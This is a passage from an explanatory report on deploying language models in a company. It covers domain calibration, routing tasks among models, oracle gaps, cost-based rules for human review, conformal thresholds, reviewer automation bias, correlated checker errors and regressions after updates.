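All these corrections need answers that people have marked right or wrong, and those answers must resemble the ones the company will get. For one confidence level in one domain, 200 marked answers with an accuracy of 83% give a standard error of 2.7 points, which is small enough to detect a 7-point gap. Covering ten levels in five domains would take 10,000 marked answers. Platt scaling and partial pooling reduce the number needed, and a stronger model could do some of the marking, but its mistakes would affect the correction.

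*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* proposes a way to correct a model's confidence in a new domain without marked answers from that domain. The method mixes marked questions from many domains in different proportions and trains a second model to predict the right correction from a few unmarked examples. It still needs marked answers from other domains, and it assumes the new domain resembles some mixture of them.

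Correcting a model's confidence with data from the wrong domain can make it less reliable than leaving it uncorrected. Fedorova and colleagues applied the corrections from each of four benchmarks to the other three, which gave 12 tests. Compared with no correction, ordinary calibration worsened the Brier score in five tests, and calibration by topic worsened it in three. The topic corrections from PopQA raised the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.432 (lower is better). Qwen3-8B gets only 21% of PopQA questions right, so those corrections lower its confidence, which is wrong for MMLU, where it gets 83% right. Corrections based only on the model's reasoning usually transferred better.

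Igoe and colleagues had more success when they trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on the third. The model kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration from training on all three, but almost none of the improvement in resolution. Calibration probably transferred well partly because half the hypotheses in each area were true. That proportion is unlikely to be so consistent across a company's domains.

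A correction can go out of date even if the domain stays the same. When Meng and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a shorter version of the same instructions, it correctly abstained on 73% of made-up questions, up from 11%. If the legal department rewrites its prompt or installs a new version of the model, it should mark a new sample of contract answers before relying on the old correction.

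## When is it worth sending different tasks to different models?

Sending tasks to different models is worthwhile when another model is much better than the main one at a kind of work that software can recognise, and when avoiding the main model's errors on that work saves more than the second model costs to run. Most of the benefit researchers have found comes from knowing a task's domain, and trying to pick the best model for each question has added little.

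The simplest way to route tasks is with a fixed table that lists one model for each domain. Someone fills in the table from test results and revises it when new models come out. The source of a task often identifies its domain. For example, contracts might arrive through the legal department's own system.

A learned router is a program that predicts which model will answer each request correctly. Many routers first convert the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for requests with similar meanings. A nearest-neighbour router then looks up the most similar past requests and picks the model that did best on them.

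A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the task to a stronger one if the answer fails a check, such as a minimum confidence or a software test. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per task, the strong one costs 10 cents, and 30% of the cheap model's answers fail the check. The average cost is then 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 4 cents per task. The cascade costs less than using the strong model for everything as long as it passes on fewer than 90% of tasks.

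However, a cascade keeps every wrong answer that passes the check. If the cheap model is overconfident about contracts, the cascade will escalate too few of them. Checking can also be expensive. *VidRouteBench* (Wang, 2026), a study of routing for AI-generated video, rejected cascades because judging a clip means running another model over its frames after paying to generate it.

### What a table gains

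A table has to beat the best single model, which is the one with the highest score over the company's whole workload. If a domain makes up a share *w* of the tasks, the specialist scores *s* there and the best single model scores *b*, then the gain in accuracy is

Σ *w*(*s* − *b*).

Suppose the legal department's company has 1,000 tasks a month: 60% coding, 30% Korean text and 10% contracts. The best single model leads in coding, but other models lead in Korean text and contracts. The costs per error are the same as before.

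| | Tasks | Best single model | Specialist | Errors avoided | Cost per error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | 92% | 92% | 0 | $20 | $0 |
| Korean text | 300 | 88% | 91% | 9 | $50 | $450 |
| Contracts | 100 | 80% | 90% | 10 | $500 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | **89.6%** | **91.5%** | **19** | | **$5,450** |

The gain in accuracy is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 points. Contracts are a tenth of the work but provide just over half of that gain and 92% of the saving.

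Some tasks will go to the wrong model. If a share *m* of a domain's tasks do, and the wrong model scores *r* there, the gain falls by Σ *wm*(*s* − *r*). Suppose the sorting software misclassifies 5% of coding tasks as contracts, and the contract specialist gets only 72% of coding tasks right. This lowers the gain by 0.6 × 0.05 × 20, or 0.6 points. If the software also sends 20% of contracts to the best single model, the gain falls by another 0.2 points, from 1.9 points to 1.1 in total.

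The overlooked contracts cost $1,000 a month, while the misplaced coding tasks cost only $120. Sending one coding task to the contract specialist costs $4 on average (20 points times $20), and leaving one contract with the best single model costs $50 (10 points times $500). If a task could be either, the software should therefore send it to the contract specialist whenever there is more than about a 7% chance that it is a contract.

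The company also has to pay for each extra model's security review, prompts and re-testing. For *N* tasks a month, with *c* as the cost of an error, the net saving is

*N* × Σ *wc*[(*s* − *b*) − *m*(*s* − *r*)] − running costs.

If each extra model costs $2,000 a month to maintain, the contract specialist is worth having even after the sorting mistakes. The Korean specialist saves at most $450 a month and would pay for itself only above about 4,400 tasks a month, so the best table here has two models.

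The November 2026 Vals Index results show a gain of the same size. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 70.1%. Keeping it for finance and coding but sending law to Gemini 4 Argon and tax to Gemini 4 Neon would have added 0.08 × 15.4 + 0.03 × 22.8, or 1.9 points. Using Neon for both law and tax would have added 1.7 points, so including Argon as a third model would have gained only about 0.2 points more.

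The gain is small mainly because law and tax make up only 11% of that index. If a company did half coding and half law, its best single model among the seven listed earlier would be Neon, with 55.2%. It could reach 59.6% by using Fable 5.2 for coding and Argon for law. A company that did only legal work would gain nothing from routing, because it would need only the best model for law.

### What learned routers add

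A learned router could in principle do better than a table by picking the right model for each question within a domain. Researchers measure the room for improvement with an oracle, a hypothetical router that chooses models using hindsight about which ones answer each question correctly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, collected answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. They tested routers separately on 20 small models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, and on 13 leading models of 2025. The routers learned from 70% of the questions and answered the other 30%. These are the equal-weight averages across datasets:

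| | Small models, 15 datasets | Leading models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.01% | 65.96% |
| Best router | 71.94% | 68.58% |
| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.10% | 69.16% |
| Oracle | 91.64% | 85.66% |

With the small models, the best router gained 3.9 points over the best single model, about a sixth of the oracle's gain. Using the best model for each dataset would have gained 5.1 points, though that figure is a little optimistic because it relies on the test results to choose the models. Still, Li and colleagues point out that the closeness of the two scores suggests routers mostly learn to tell broad domains apart, such as mathematics and code.

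Avengers, the best router in both halves of the study, works much like a lookup table. It groups similar training questions into 64 clusters, then sends each new question to the model that did best in its cluster. A version called Avengers-Pro also accounts for cost. When Li and colleagues switched to a far smaller embedding model, the router's score with small models fell by only 0.9 points, which suggests that it doesn't rely on subtle differences between questions.

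Routing can also save money. One setting of Avengers-Pro matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model, at 32% lower cost. But a poor router can be less accurate than a single model. RouterDC, which trains a network of about seven billion parameters to choose among the small models, scored 61.3%, almost seven points below the best single model. A cascade called FrugalGPT cost less than half as much as GPT-5 but scored six points lower.

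One of the runner-up scores, the best average from a method called GraphRouter (67.8%), looks too high. A low-cost setting of GraphRouter had almost the same cost and scores as the model Qwen3-235B on nine datasets, which suggests that it sent nearly everything to that model. On the tenth, it scored 11 points higher than Qwen3-235B for the same cost. The most likely explanation is a difference in grading, which would also inflate GraphRouter's best average.

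In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. The best result on each benchmark was still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, which always picks the best model for each query. Simple nearest-neighbour routing was among the top three methods on all five benchmarks.

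Some pairs of these routers picked different models for up to 70% of the questions, but in those cases each router's choice was better about as often as it was worse.

In four of the benchmarks, questions that few models could answer made up 9% to 16% of the total but accounted for 53% to 68% of the gap to the oracle. The routers mostly chose the models that were strongest overall, even though the model with the right answer was often a weaker one. Li and colleagues found the same problem with Avengers, which picked a correct model only about a quarter of the time when at most three of the 20 small models were right.

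A company is unlikely to get much more from a router just by collecting more past questions. Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger embedding model and trained it specifically for routing. Eight routers improved by an average of 1.24 points, which left them 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour routing matched their average with the same extra data but no special training.

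### A table tested on newer models

The most recent test of a fixed table is a pilot from August 2026. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 294 questions, 98 each in English, Korean and Hindi. The questions covered seven task types, including coding, mathematics, extracting data from documents and calling software tools.

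Lee ran everything twice with identical settings, chosen to make the models' answers as repeatable as possible. Even so, 5.37% of the 4,116 results changed between right and wrong. About 12% of the coding results changed, but only one of the 588 mathematics results did. A company comparing models on code should therefore run its tests several times.

In the main analysis, an answer counted as correct only if the model got it right both times:

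| | Correct answers out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 5) | 245 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

A table based on task type recovered 21 of the 29 questions that the oracle could add. Including language recovered two more, leaving six for a learned router to find. Lee had planned to consider building a router only if the oracle's lead was at least five points. The lead was almost ten, but Lee didn't build one because task type and language accounted for most of it.

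The table that Lee adopted got 262 questions right for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 with Opus 5. It fell short of 268 because, to save money, Lee used the cheaper model when a more expensive one led by a single question and the lead didn't hold in both runs.

These results are probably too good, because Lee filled in the table and scored it using the same 294 questions. This is the winner's curse again, since each row uses the best of 14 models. Suppose all 14 were equally good at every task, with 83% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6 between their results. By a rough calculation, choosing the best model for each task type would still make the table look about 11 questions better than the best single model. Luck could explain perhaps half of the 21-question advantage.

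The questions within each task type also came from a single source, so the table may have matched models to particular datasets rather than to task types. A company's coding tasks are likely to be more varied. The company would also have to identify each task's type, whereas the types were known in advance for Lee's table.

The changes between runs are less of a concern because they largely cancelled out within each model's total. Opus 5 lost four questions in the second run and gained seven, so its score rose by only three. A 17-question lead over Opus 5 is too large for rerunning alone to explain.

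The cost comparison makes routing look more valuable than it was. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 244 questions right, one fewer than Opus 5, at 15% of the list price, so a company could probably have made most of the saving by switching to that one model. The adopted table was also more expensive than necessary, since 88% of its cost went on 14 Korean coding questions sent to Claude Fable 5. Two versions that sent all coding questions to Grok 4.3 got 259 and 264 questions right, for $0.51 and $0.54.

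### Is the oracle gap just noise?

The difference in accuracy between the best single model and the oracle is called the oracle gap. Some of this gap is due to chance, though companies that sell routing can present it as improvement their product could deliver. Suppose five identical models each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly. The chance that at least one of them gets it right is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Tested once on many such questions, they would show an oracle gap of about 47 points, even though choosing between them would be pointless.

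Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, looked for this effect in five copies of one model that they had trained identically except for the random seed. Each copy answered 240 geometry problems 16 times. The researchers counted a problem as covered if a copy got it right at least 10% of the time. By that measure, the oracle was 11.3 points ahead of the best single copy.

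They then randomly reassigned the 80 results for each problem among the five copies. This removed any real differences between the copies, but the average gap was still 9.6 points. When they used half of the answers to choose a copy for each problem and the other half to score it, the gap was only 2.0 points. None of the routers they tried produced a detectable gain.

That is strong evidence that most of the gap in this group of models was noise, but the copies were unusually similar. The test would also miss a real gap of about five points half the time. Copies trained more intensively on different data did specialise.

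Models from different developers have more real differences. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers per question from 21 models on 16 benchmarks. They used these to estimate the accuracy of an oracle that picks the best model for each question, correcting for lucky answers. The uncorrected accuracy was up to 8.7% too high. After the correction, the oracle's accuracy averaged 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark.

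The paper describes this as a 54% reduction in errors, but that figure is the average of 16 separate percentages, which gives a lot of weight to benchmarks where the best model was already almost perfect, such as one where accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.5%. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a 36% reduction. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which develops model routers, so they have an interest in the gap being large.

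Lu and colleagues also found that most of the gap persisted when they collected ten answers per question from nine models and counted a model as correct if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and it kept about 93% of its lead over the best router.

This probably overstates what a router could gain. A model that is right six times out of ten counts as correct under majority voting, but a company that asks it once has a 40% chance of a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues also compared the new oracle with the router's old score, without recalculating that score by majority vote.

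Wang's result for video fell in between. Wang used one set of clips to choose the best model and settings for each prompt, then scored those choices on a second set made with a different random seed. On the second set, 47% of the gap remained.

The studies disagree mostly because they tested different groups of models and defined success differently. Noise explains nearly all of the gap between near-identical models that have each answered only a few times, but much less of the gap between models from different developers.

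### Why a real gap can be out of reach

Two models can differ consistently in which questions they get right without a router being able to use the difference. Suppose each has memorised a different random 80% of the world's rules on notice periods. For 96% of the questions, at least one of the models can give the right answer, and repeating the test would give the same results. But if nothing in a question indicates which model can answer it, a router that reads only the question can't do better than 80%.

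Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate these limits mathematically. Let *Z* be everything a router knows before any model answers, and let *R* be 1 if a given model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best possible router picks the model with the highest chance of being right given *Z*, so its accuracy is

E[max P(*R* = 1 | *Z*)],

where the maximum is taken over the models and E means the average over all questions. The oracle's accuracy is E[max *R*], because it picks after seeing the results. The best possible router can never do worse than the best single model or better than the oracle. An actual router may fall short of the best possible one, and can even do worse than the best single model.

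One study tested eight small models on four benchmarks and found oracle gaps, the advantage of perfect routing over the best single model, of 9.7 to 30.7 points. The gaps were statistically significant on all four benchmarks, even after allowing for the best single model having been chosen on the same questions. The best router gained only 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, the study was too small to establish that any router in its main comparison helped, or to rule out gains of 12 points or more.

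Guessing may explain part of these gaps. Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and the models' choices didn't vary at random between runs. If eight models each guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 90% of the questions. Each model would repeat its lucky guesses, so rerunning the test or using majority voting wouldn't remove them. But a lucky guess on one question doesn't help a router predict which model will get the next one right.

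How good does a router have to be? It can make a difference only on questions where some models succeed and others fail. If these are a share *D* of all questions, the router picks a failing model on a share *e* of them, and the oracle gap is *L*, then

gain over the best single model = *L* − *De*.

In the geometry study, *D* was 23.3% and *L* was 11.3 points. Even if the whole gap had been real, a router would have had to choose a successful copy on more than 52% of those problems just to match the best single copy. A company therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether a router will help.

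Routers do much better when something in the task predicts which model will succeed. Cakiroglu and colleagues created this condition artificially by giving each copy an advantage on problems with a particular feature, and a router recovered 7.9 of the 14.6 points available. Wang's video router also worked fairly well, recovering about 29% of the gap. Many of its options were the same model at cheaper settings, and the prompt helped predict when a cheaper setting would be good enough. The same method found almost no predictable differences among 12 commercial video models.

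A router would have more information if it let the models start answering before it chose one. Lu and colleagues suggest using partial answers or the model's confidence after a first attempt. This would make the router more like a cascade, with the same extra cost and need for a reliable check. Fowler and colleagues estimate that choosing the best of several finished answers could cut errors by 82%, but their calculation assumes a judge that is free and never wrong.

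### Routing in products

According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Hugging Face's HuggingChat Omni both choose between models in real time. The best public test of a commercial router is Li and colleagues' evaluation of the automatic option on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. In December 2025 that option could choose from 28 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and customers couldn't change the list.

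| Nine datasets | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | $107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.6% | $3 |
| OpenRouter's automatic option | 49.7% | $82 |

OpenRouter's router cost about a quarter less than GPT-5 but scored 16 points lower. Qwen3-235B, which wasn't on the router's list of models, scored higher for less than a twentieth of the cost. The router may have done better on everyday requests than on these difficult questions, and the product has probably changed since. But the results show that a company shouldn't assume a commercial router will beat a good single model.

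A company that uses a service that chooses a model for each task should record which model handled each one, so that it can calculate error rates by model and domain. It also needs to repeat its tests when the provider changes the list of models, even if the company's own software stays the same.

Speed can be another reason to choose a particular model. In Li and colleagues' study, two models had almost the same accuracy and cost on a set of tool-use tasks, but one took an estimated 32 seconds and the other 262. For a customer service chat, this difference could matter more than a point or two of accuracy.

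### Choosing between a table and one model

A fixed table makes the most sense when the gaps between models are large and hold up on new tasks, and when each task's domain is easy to identify. It is especially useful when errors in a small domain are expensive. The legal department's contracts fit this description because the specialist leads by ten points, the files arrive through a separate system, and each error costs $500.

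A company should stay with one model if the leading candidates score within a point or two of each other on its own work. Mixed tasks are also a reason to use one model. If an employee needs to check a Korean contract against a pricing spreadsheet, no row of the table clearly applies, and splitting the job between models adds chances for mistakes.

Too little test data is another reason not to split tasks between models. A routing table based on a few dozen items per domain could easily list models that were just lucky. Even a ten-point lead takes about 100 contracts to detect reliably if the two models disagree on 14% of them.

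Each extra model also adds security work. The models in Gray Swan's tests differed greatly in how easily hidden instructions could take them over, so a company that adds a weak one gives attackers an easier way in. The company also has to measure and correct each model's confidence separately, and do so again whenever a developer releases a new version.

The company can start with its best single model and add a specialist only for the domain where errors do the most harm, provided the specialist still reduces that harm on new test items. A learned router is worth using only if it outperforms this fixed two-model assignment on tasks not used to build either.

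## How should domain error rates decide what people review?

People should review an output when the errors they can expect to prevent cost more than the review. Suppose a model has an error rate *e* in some domain, an undetected error costs *c*, a reviewer catches a share *r* of the errors, and a review costs *k*. Review is then worthwhile if

*e* × *c* × *r* > *k*.

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. If fixing an error costs money even when someone catches it, *c* is the cost of a missed error minus the cost of a caught one. The break-even error rate is *k*/(*cr*), and the company should review domains with error rates above it.

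Suppose the legal department uses a model to check 1,000 documents a month. Of these, 80% are non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), where the model's error rate is 0.5%, and 20% are supplier contracts, where it is 8%. An undetected error costs $500. A review costs $6 and catches 80% of errors, so the break-even error rate is 6/(500 × 0.8), or 1.5%.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Undetected errors | Cost of errors | Total |
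|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | 20 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Review everything | $6,000 | 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Review only contracts | $1,200 | 7.2 | $3,600 | **$4,800** |
| Review only NDAs | $4,800 | 16.8 | $8,400 | $13,200 |

The model's average error rate is 2%, which is above the break-even rate. A manager who knew only the average would therefore review everything and spend $3,200 more than necessary. Each NDA review costs $6 and prevents an average loss of $2, which would rise to only $2.50 if the reviewer never missed an error.

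If the lawyers don't have time to review every domain above break-even, they should start where an hour of review prevents the largest loss, which isn't always the domain with the most errors. For example, at the earlier figure of $20 per coding error, reviewing code with an 8% error rate would prevent only $1.28 in losses per review.

### When the estimates are wrong

A wrong error rate does the most damage in a domain that nobody reviews, because a missing review can let a $500 error through, while an unnecessary one wastes at most $6. If the true rate for NDAs were 3%, reviewing only contracts would cost $14,800 a month, compared with $10,000 for reviewing everything. If the true rate for contracts were 1%, reviewing them would waste only $400 a month.

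Reviewers also get tired. If their catch rate fell to 40%, the break-even error rate would double to 3%. Reviewing contracts would still save money, unless the catch rate fell below 15%. But reviewing everything would cost $12,000, more than reviewing nothing. Adding the NDAs could also tire the reviewers and lower their catch rate on the contracts.

Some reviewers also introduce mistakes. If they add errors to 1% of the correct documents, and each of these errors costs $500, the break-even error rate rises from 1.5% to about 2.7%. The effect is largest in accurate domains because almost every document is already right.

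### How much evidence does a domain need?

Before the department stops reviewing NDAs, it needs evidence that their error rate is below 1.5%. Suppose lawyers check *n* randomly chosen NDAs and find no errors. If the true error rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of this is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

Setting the probability of finding no errors in *n* cases equal to 5% and solving for the error rate *e* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. With 300 error-free cases, the limit is 1%. 200 error-free cases are enough to bring the limit down to the department's break-even rate of 1.5%.

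A good model will often fail this test by bad luck. With a true error rate of 0.5%, the chance of 200 clean cases in a row is only 37%. The department can allow for a few errors if it checks more cases:

| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Cases needed for 1% | Cases needed for 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 200 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 | 320 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 420 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 780 | 520 |

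It should choose the number of cases in advance. If it stops as soon as the results look good enough, the true confidence is below 95%.

The limit also holds only if the checkers find every error. If they catch 80%, it becomes 3/(0.8*n*), and 300 apparently clean cases support only a 1.25% limit. Similar cases also provide less evidence, so 300 NDAs from one supplier's template would show little about other templates. If the department tests five domains and wants 95% confidence in all the limits together, each domain needs about 460 clean cases for a 1% limit instead of 300.

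The department can keep checking a random 5% of NDAs after it stops routine review, which is 40 documents a month for $240. If the error rate jumped to 8%, reviewers who miss a fifth of errors would still have a 93% chance of catching at least one in the first month. If it rose only to 2%, the chance would be 47%, so smaller changes could take several months to notice.

### Reviewing only the doubtful answers

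Within a domain, the model's confidence can help decide which outputs to review. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and a person handles the rest. Under the cost rule, the department should review any answer with more than a 1.5% chance of being wrong. If the confidence figures are accurate in that domain, the threshold is therefore 98.5%.

Suppose the model is confident enough about half of the 200 contracts for them to skip review, and its error rate is 1% on those and 15% on the others. Reviewing only the less certain half reduces the department's total cost from $4,800 to $4,600. The saving is small, but it would grow if a larger share of answers could safely skip review.

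Confidence figures often need correction, as the earlier results on calibration showed. Conformal risk control avoids taking them at face value by choosing the threshold from cases that people have already checked. It assigns a loss of 1 when the model answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or passes the case to a person. With *n* checked cases and an error budget α, it picks the lowest confidence threshold at which

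(accepted wrong answers + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 checked contracts and a 2% budget, up to 19 accepted answers can be wrong. The expected loss on a new contract is then at most 2%. This holds even if the confidence figures are badly calibrated, but the checked and new contracts must be exchangeable, meaning they are like random draws from the same pile. With poor confidence figures, more contracts go to people for review.

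The 2% is a share of all contracts, including those that people handle. If the model answers only half of them, up to 4% of its answers could be wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that the acceptance thresholds in classical methods generally don't guarantee an error rate among accepted answers either. Some newer methods do this by calculating an upper confidence limit for that rate. In this invented example, lawyers have checked 400 contracts:

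| Confidence threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 220 | 4 | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 300 | 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| None | 400 | 32 | 8.0% | 10.6% |

With a budget of 5%, the department starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it as long as the limit stays within the budget, so it accepts answers with at least 90% confidence. None of these thresholds would meet a budget of 1.5%, so a department that wanted to be sure of staying below break-even would need more checked contracts or have to review every contract.

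### A separate threshold for each group

A single threshold for all domains can meet the budget overall while one domain far exceeds it, as the earlier example of coding and contract answers showed. The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each domain using that domain's checked cases.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Their method arranges groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within a subject. It tries the threshold for a question's most specific group first and falls back on broader groups if the question doesn't pass. It uses a Bonferroni correction to keep the total chance of exceeding the budget at 5%.

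The study tested three small models on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions with an error budget of 10%. Each of its 500 trials randomly split the questions in half, set the thresholds on one half and measured the results on the other.

| | One threshold: answered | Errors | Trials over budget | Group thresholds: answered | Errors | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
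| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The group thresholds worked, but with Qwen3-4B, people would have to review 52% of the questions instead of 15%. If each review costs $6 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the extra reviews would save money when an error costs more than about $55. That is well below the legal department's $500 per error, but well above the earlier $20 for a coding error.

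The results are weaker evidence for domain thresholds than they seem. These science questions had no subject labels, so the researchers grouped them by difficulty, using the same confidence score that the thresholds use. The group thresholds may have acted much like one stricter threshold. On MMLU-Pro, which does have subject labels, Llama still exceeded the 10% budget by 1.4 points in the worst group, and the other models answered nothing at that budget.

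The single threshold also exceeded the allowed error rate in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method is supposed to keep this to 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of checked questions, but the confidence limit they use already allows for small samples. A more likely cause is that the method tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, which raises the odds of keeping one that passed by luck. Random variation in the other half of the questions would add to the problem.

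The best argument for groups comes from a different test, in which the researchers changed the mix of easy and hard questions after setting the threshold. The single threshold then went over budget in up to 47% of trials. A company whose mix of work changes from month to month should expect similar overruns.

Salem and colleagues apply the rule of three to their own zero-failure results and note that no failures in 500 trials is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 0.6%. Even that figure is optimistic for new questions, because all the trials reshuffled the same 1,172 questions.

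### Reviewers who trust the model too much

The cost rule depends on the catch rate, which can fall even when reviewers have plenty of time. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. People trust accurate systems more, and they are less likely to notice when a system they trust fails. A lawyer reviewing NDAs with a 0.5% error rate sees 199 correct ones for every one with a mistake, which makes it hard to keep reading closely.

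Overreliance can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the model gets 8% of contracts wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of those errors, the department's recorded error rate will be 6.4%. If they start approving nearly everything and catch only 15%, the recorded rate will fall to 1.2%. That is below the break-even rate, so the department might stop reviewing contracts because the model seems to have improved. Before using the recorded rate, the department should divide it by the catch rate to estimate the true error rate.

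To measure the catch rate, the department can slip contracts with known errors into the lawyers' normal work. If the lawyers catch 40 out of 50 errors, the true rate is probably between 69% and 91%. That is precise enough, because reviewing contracts is worthwhile at any catch rate above 15%. The planted errors should come from the model's real mistakes, since an invented error may be easier to spot than a missing clause in an otherwise convincing summary.

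Warning reviewers about automation bias is probably not enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, identifies a system's design and context of use as causes of the bias. The department could, for example, have lawyers look for the liability clause themselves before they see the model's answer. This would take longer, so the department should compare the extra time with the improvement in the catch rate.

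### Can a second model do the checking?

A second model can check outputs for a few cents each, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose both models get 8% of contracts wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the second would miss 8% of the first one's errors, leaving errors in 0.64% of contracts. That would be below the department's break-even rate, so it could stop human review of contracts.

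But if the second model misses half the clauses the first one missed, 4% of contracts will still contain an error. Each human review would then cost $6 and prevent an average loss of $16. A department that wrongly assumed the errors were unrelated and stopped reviewing its 200 contracts would lose a net $2,000 a month.

Studies of several kinds of task have found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture, and when they were individually more accurate.

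*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar models are, correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models were more similar to each other, including within individual categories of questions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

The largest figure comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. When three equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

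(1 + 2ρ)/3.

This reduces the variance by only 15% at 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2, which the paper says is typical of human forecasters.

However, shared flaws don't explain all of that correlation. Two perfect forecasters who both give a 70% chance to an event that then doesn't happen have exactly the same error. The human figures come from other research, so differences between the questions could explain some of the contrast. The correlation could be quite different for contract review, because a contract either contains a clause or it doesn't.

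These studies don't cover the newest models, but they suggest choosing a checker from a different developer. The two most accurate models may be a poor pair, since accurate models tend to share more errors. The department should collect contracts that the first model got wrong, give them to the candidate checker and count how many of the errors it catches. It should do this separately for each domain and count false alarms too, because someone has to deal with them.

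### What happens after an update?

A record of clean cases applies only to the model version that produced it. As happened with the Kimi upgrade, a new version can score higher on average and still be worse at some tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured this by running each of 900 benchmark items 50 times on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared the models across the two successive upgrades and the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol.

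An item counted as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 points and the change passed a statistical test that allows for the number of items. This procedure found no changes in at least 95% of random shuffles of the results between the two versions.

| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Items | Change in average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | 500 | +2.3 points | 41 | 25 |
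| Olympiad mathematics | 100 | +7.3 points | 17 | 6 |
| Following instructions | 300 | +1.9 points | 34 | 25 |
| **Total** | 900 | | **92** | **56** |

All three averages rose, but 56 of the 900 items got reliably worse. In the next upgrade, to Sol, 77 items got worse and 67 got better. The knowledge average rose by another 1.4 points, while the averages for mathematics and instructions fell by about four points each.

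These proportions are probably higher than a typical company would see. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many items that the models got right only some of the time, because an item that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. They rejected MMLU-Pro, where only 2 of the 30 items they tried were of this kind.

The type of failure also matters. Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following instructions under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when marking tolerated small differences in format. A lawyer reading the output might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often with Sol.

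Across the three comparisons, there were 202 cases of an item getting reliably worse. Running each item once per version would have missed more than half of them, since only 87 showed a change from right to wrong in a single run. Only half of all the right-to-wrong changes in single runs were reliable declines.

The results by subject need more caution because there were only 57 medical questions and 6 legal ones. In the first upgrade, the medical score fell by 3.2 points even though the knowledge average rose, and the legal score rose by 24 points. Repeating six questions 50 times gives a precise result for those six, but little evidence about other legal questions. A department with a limited budget should therefore add more contracts to its test before it adds more repeats.

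Some domains need more repeats than others, as Lee's coding and mathematics results showed. NIST's *New Report* compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered a given question more consistently when it involved reading a table than when it involved judging whether an argument was valid.

### A rule for re-testing

An upgrade can reduce a company's total errors and still cost it money. Suppose a new version halves the error rate on the legal department's contracts, from 8% to 4%, but raises the rate on NDAs from 0.5% to 1.2%. Total errors fall from 20 to 17.6 per 1,000 documents. But the additional errors are in documents that nobody reviews, so the monthly cost rises from $4,800 to $6,800. Since 1.2% is still below the break-even rate, reviewing the NDAs would cost more than it saved. The department would do better to keep the old version for NDAs as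 long as the developer offers it.

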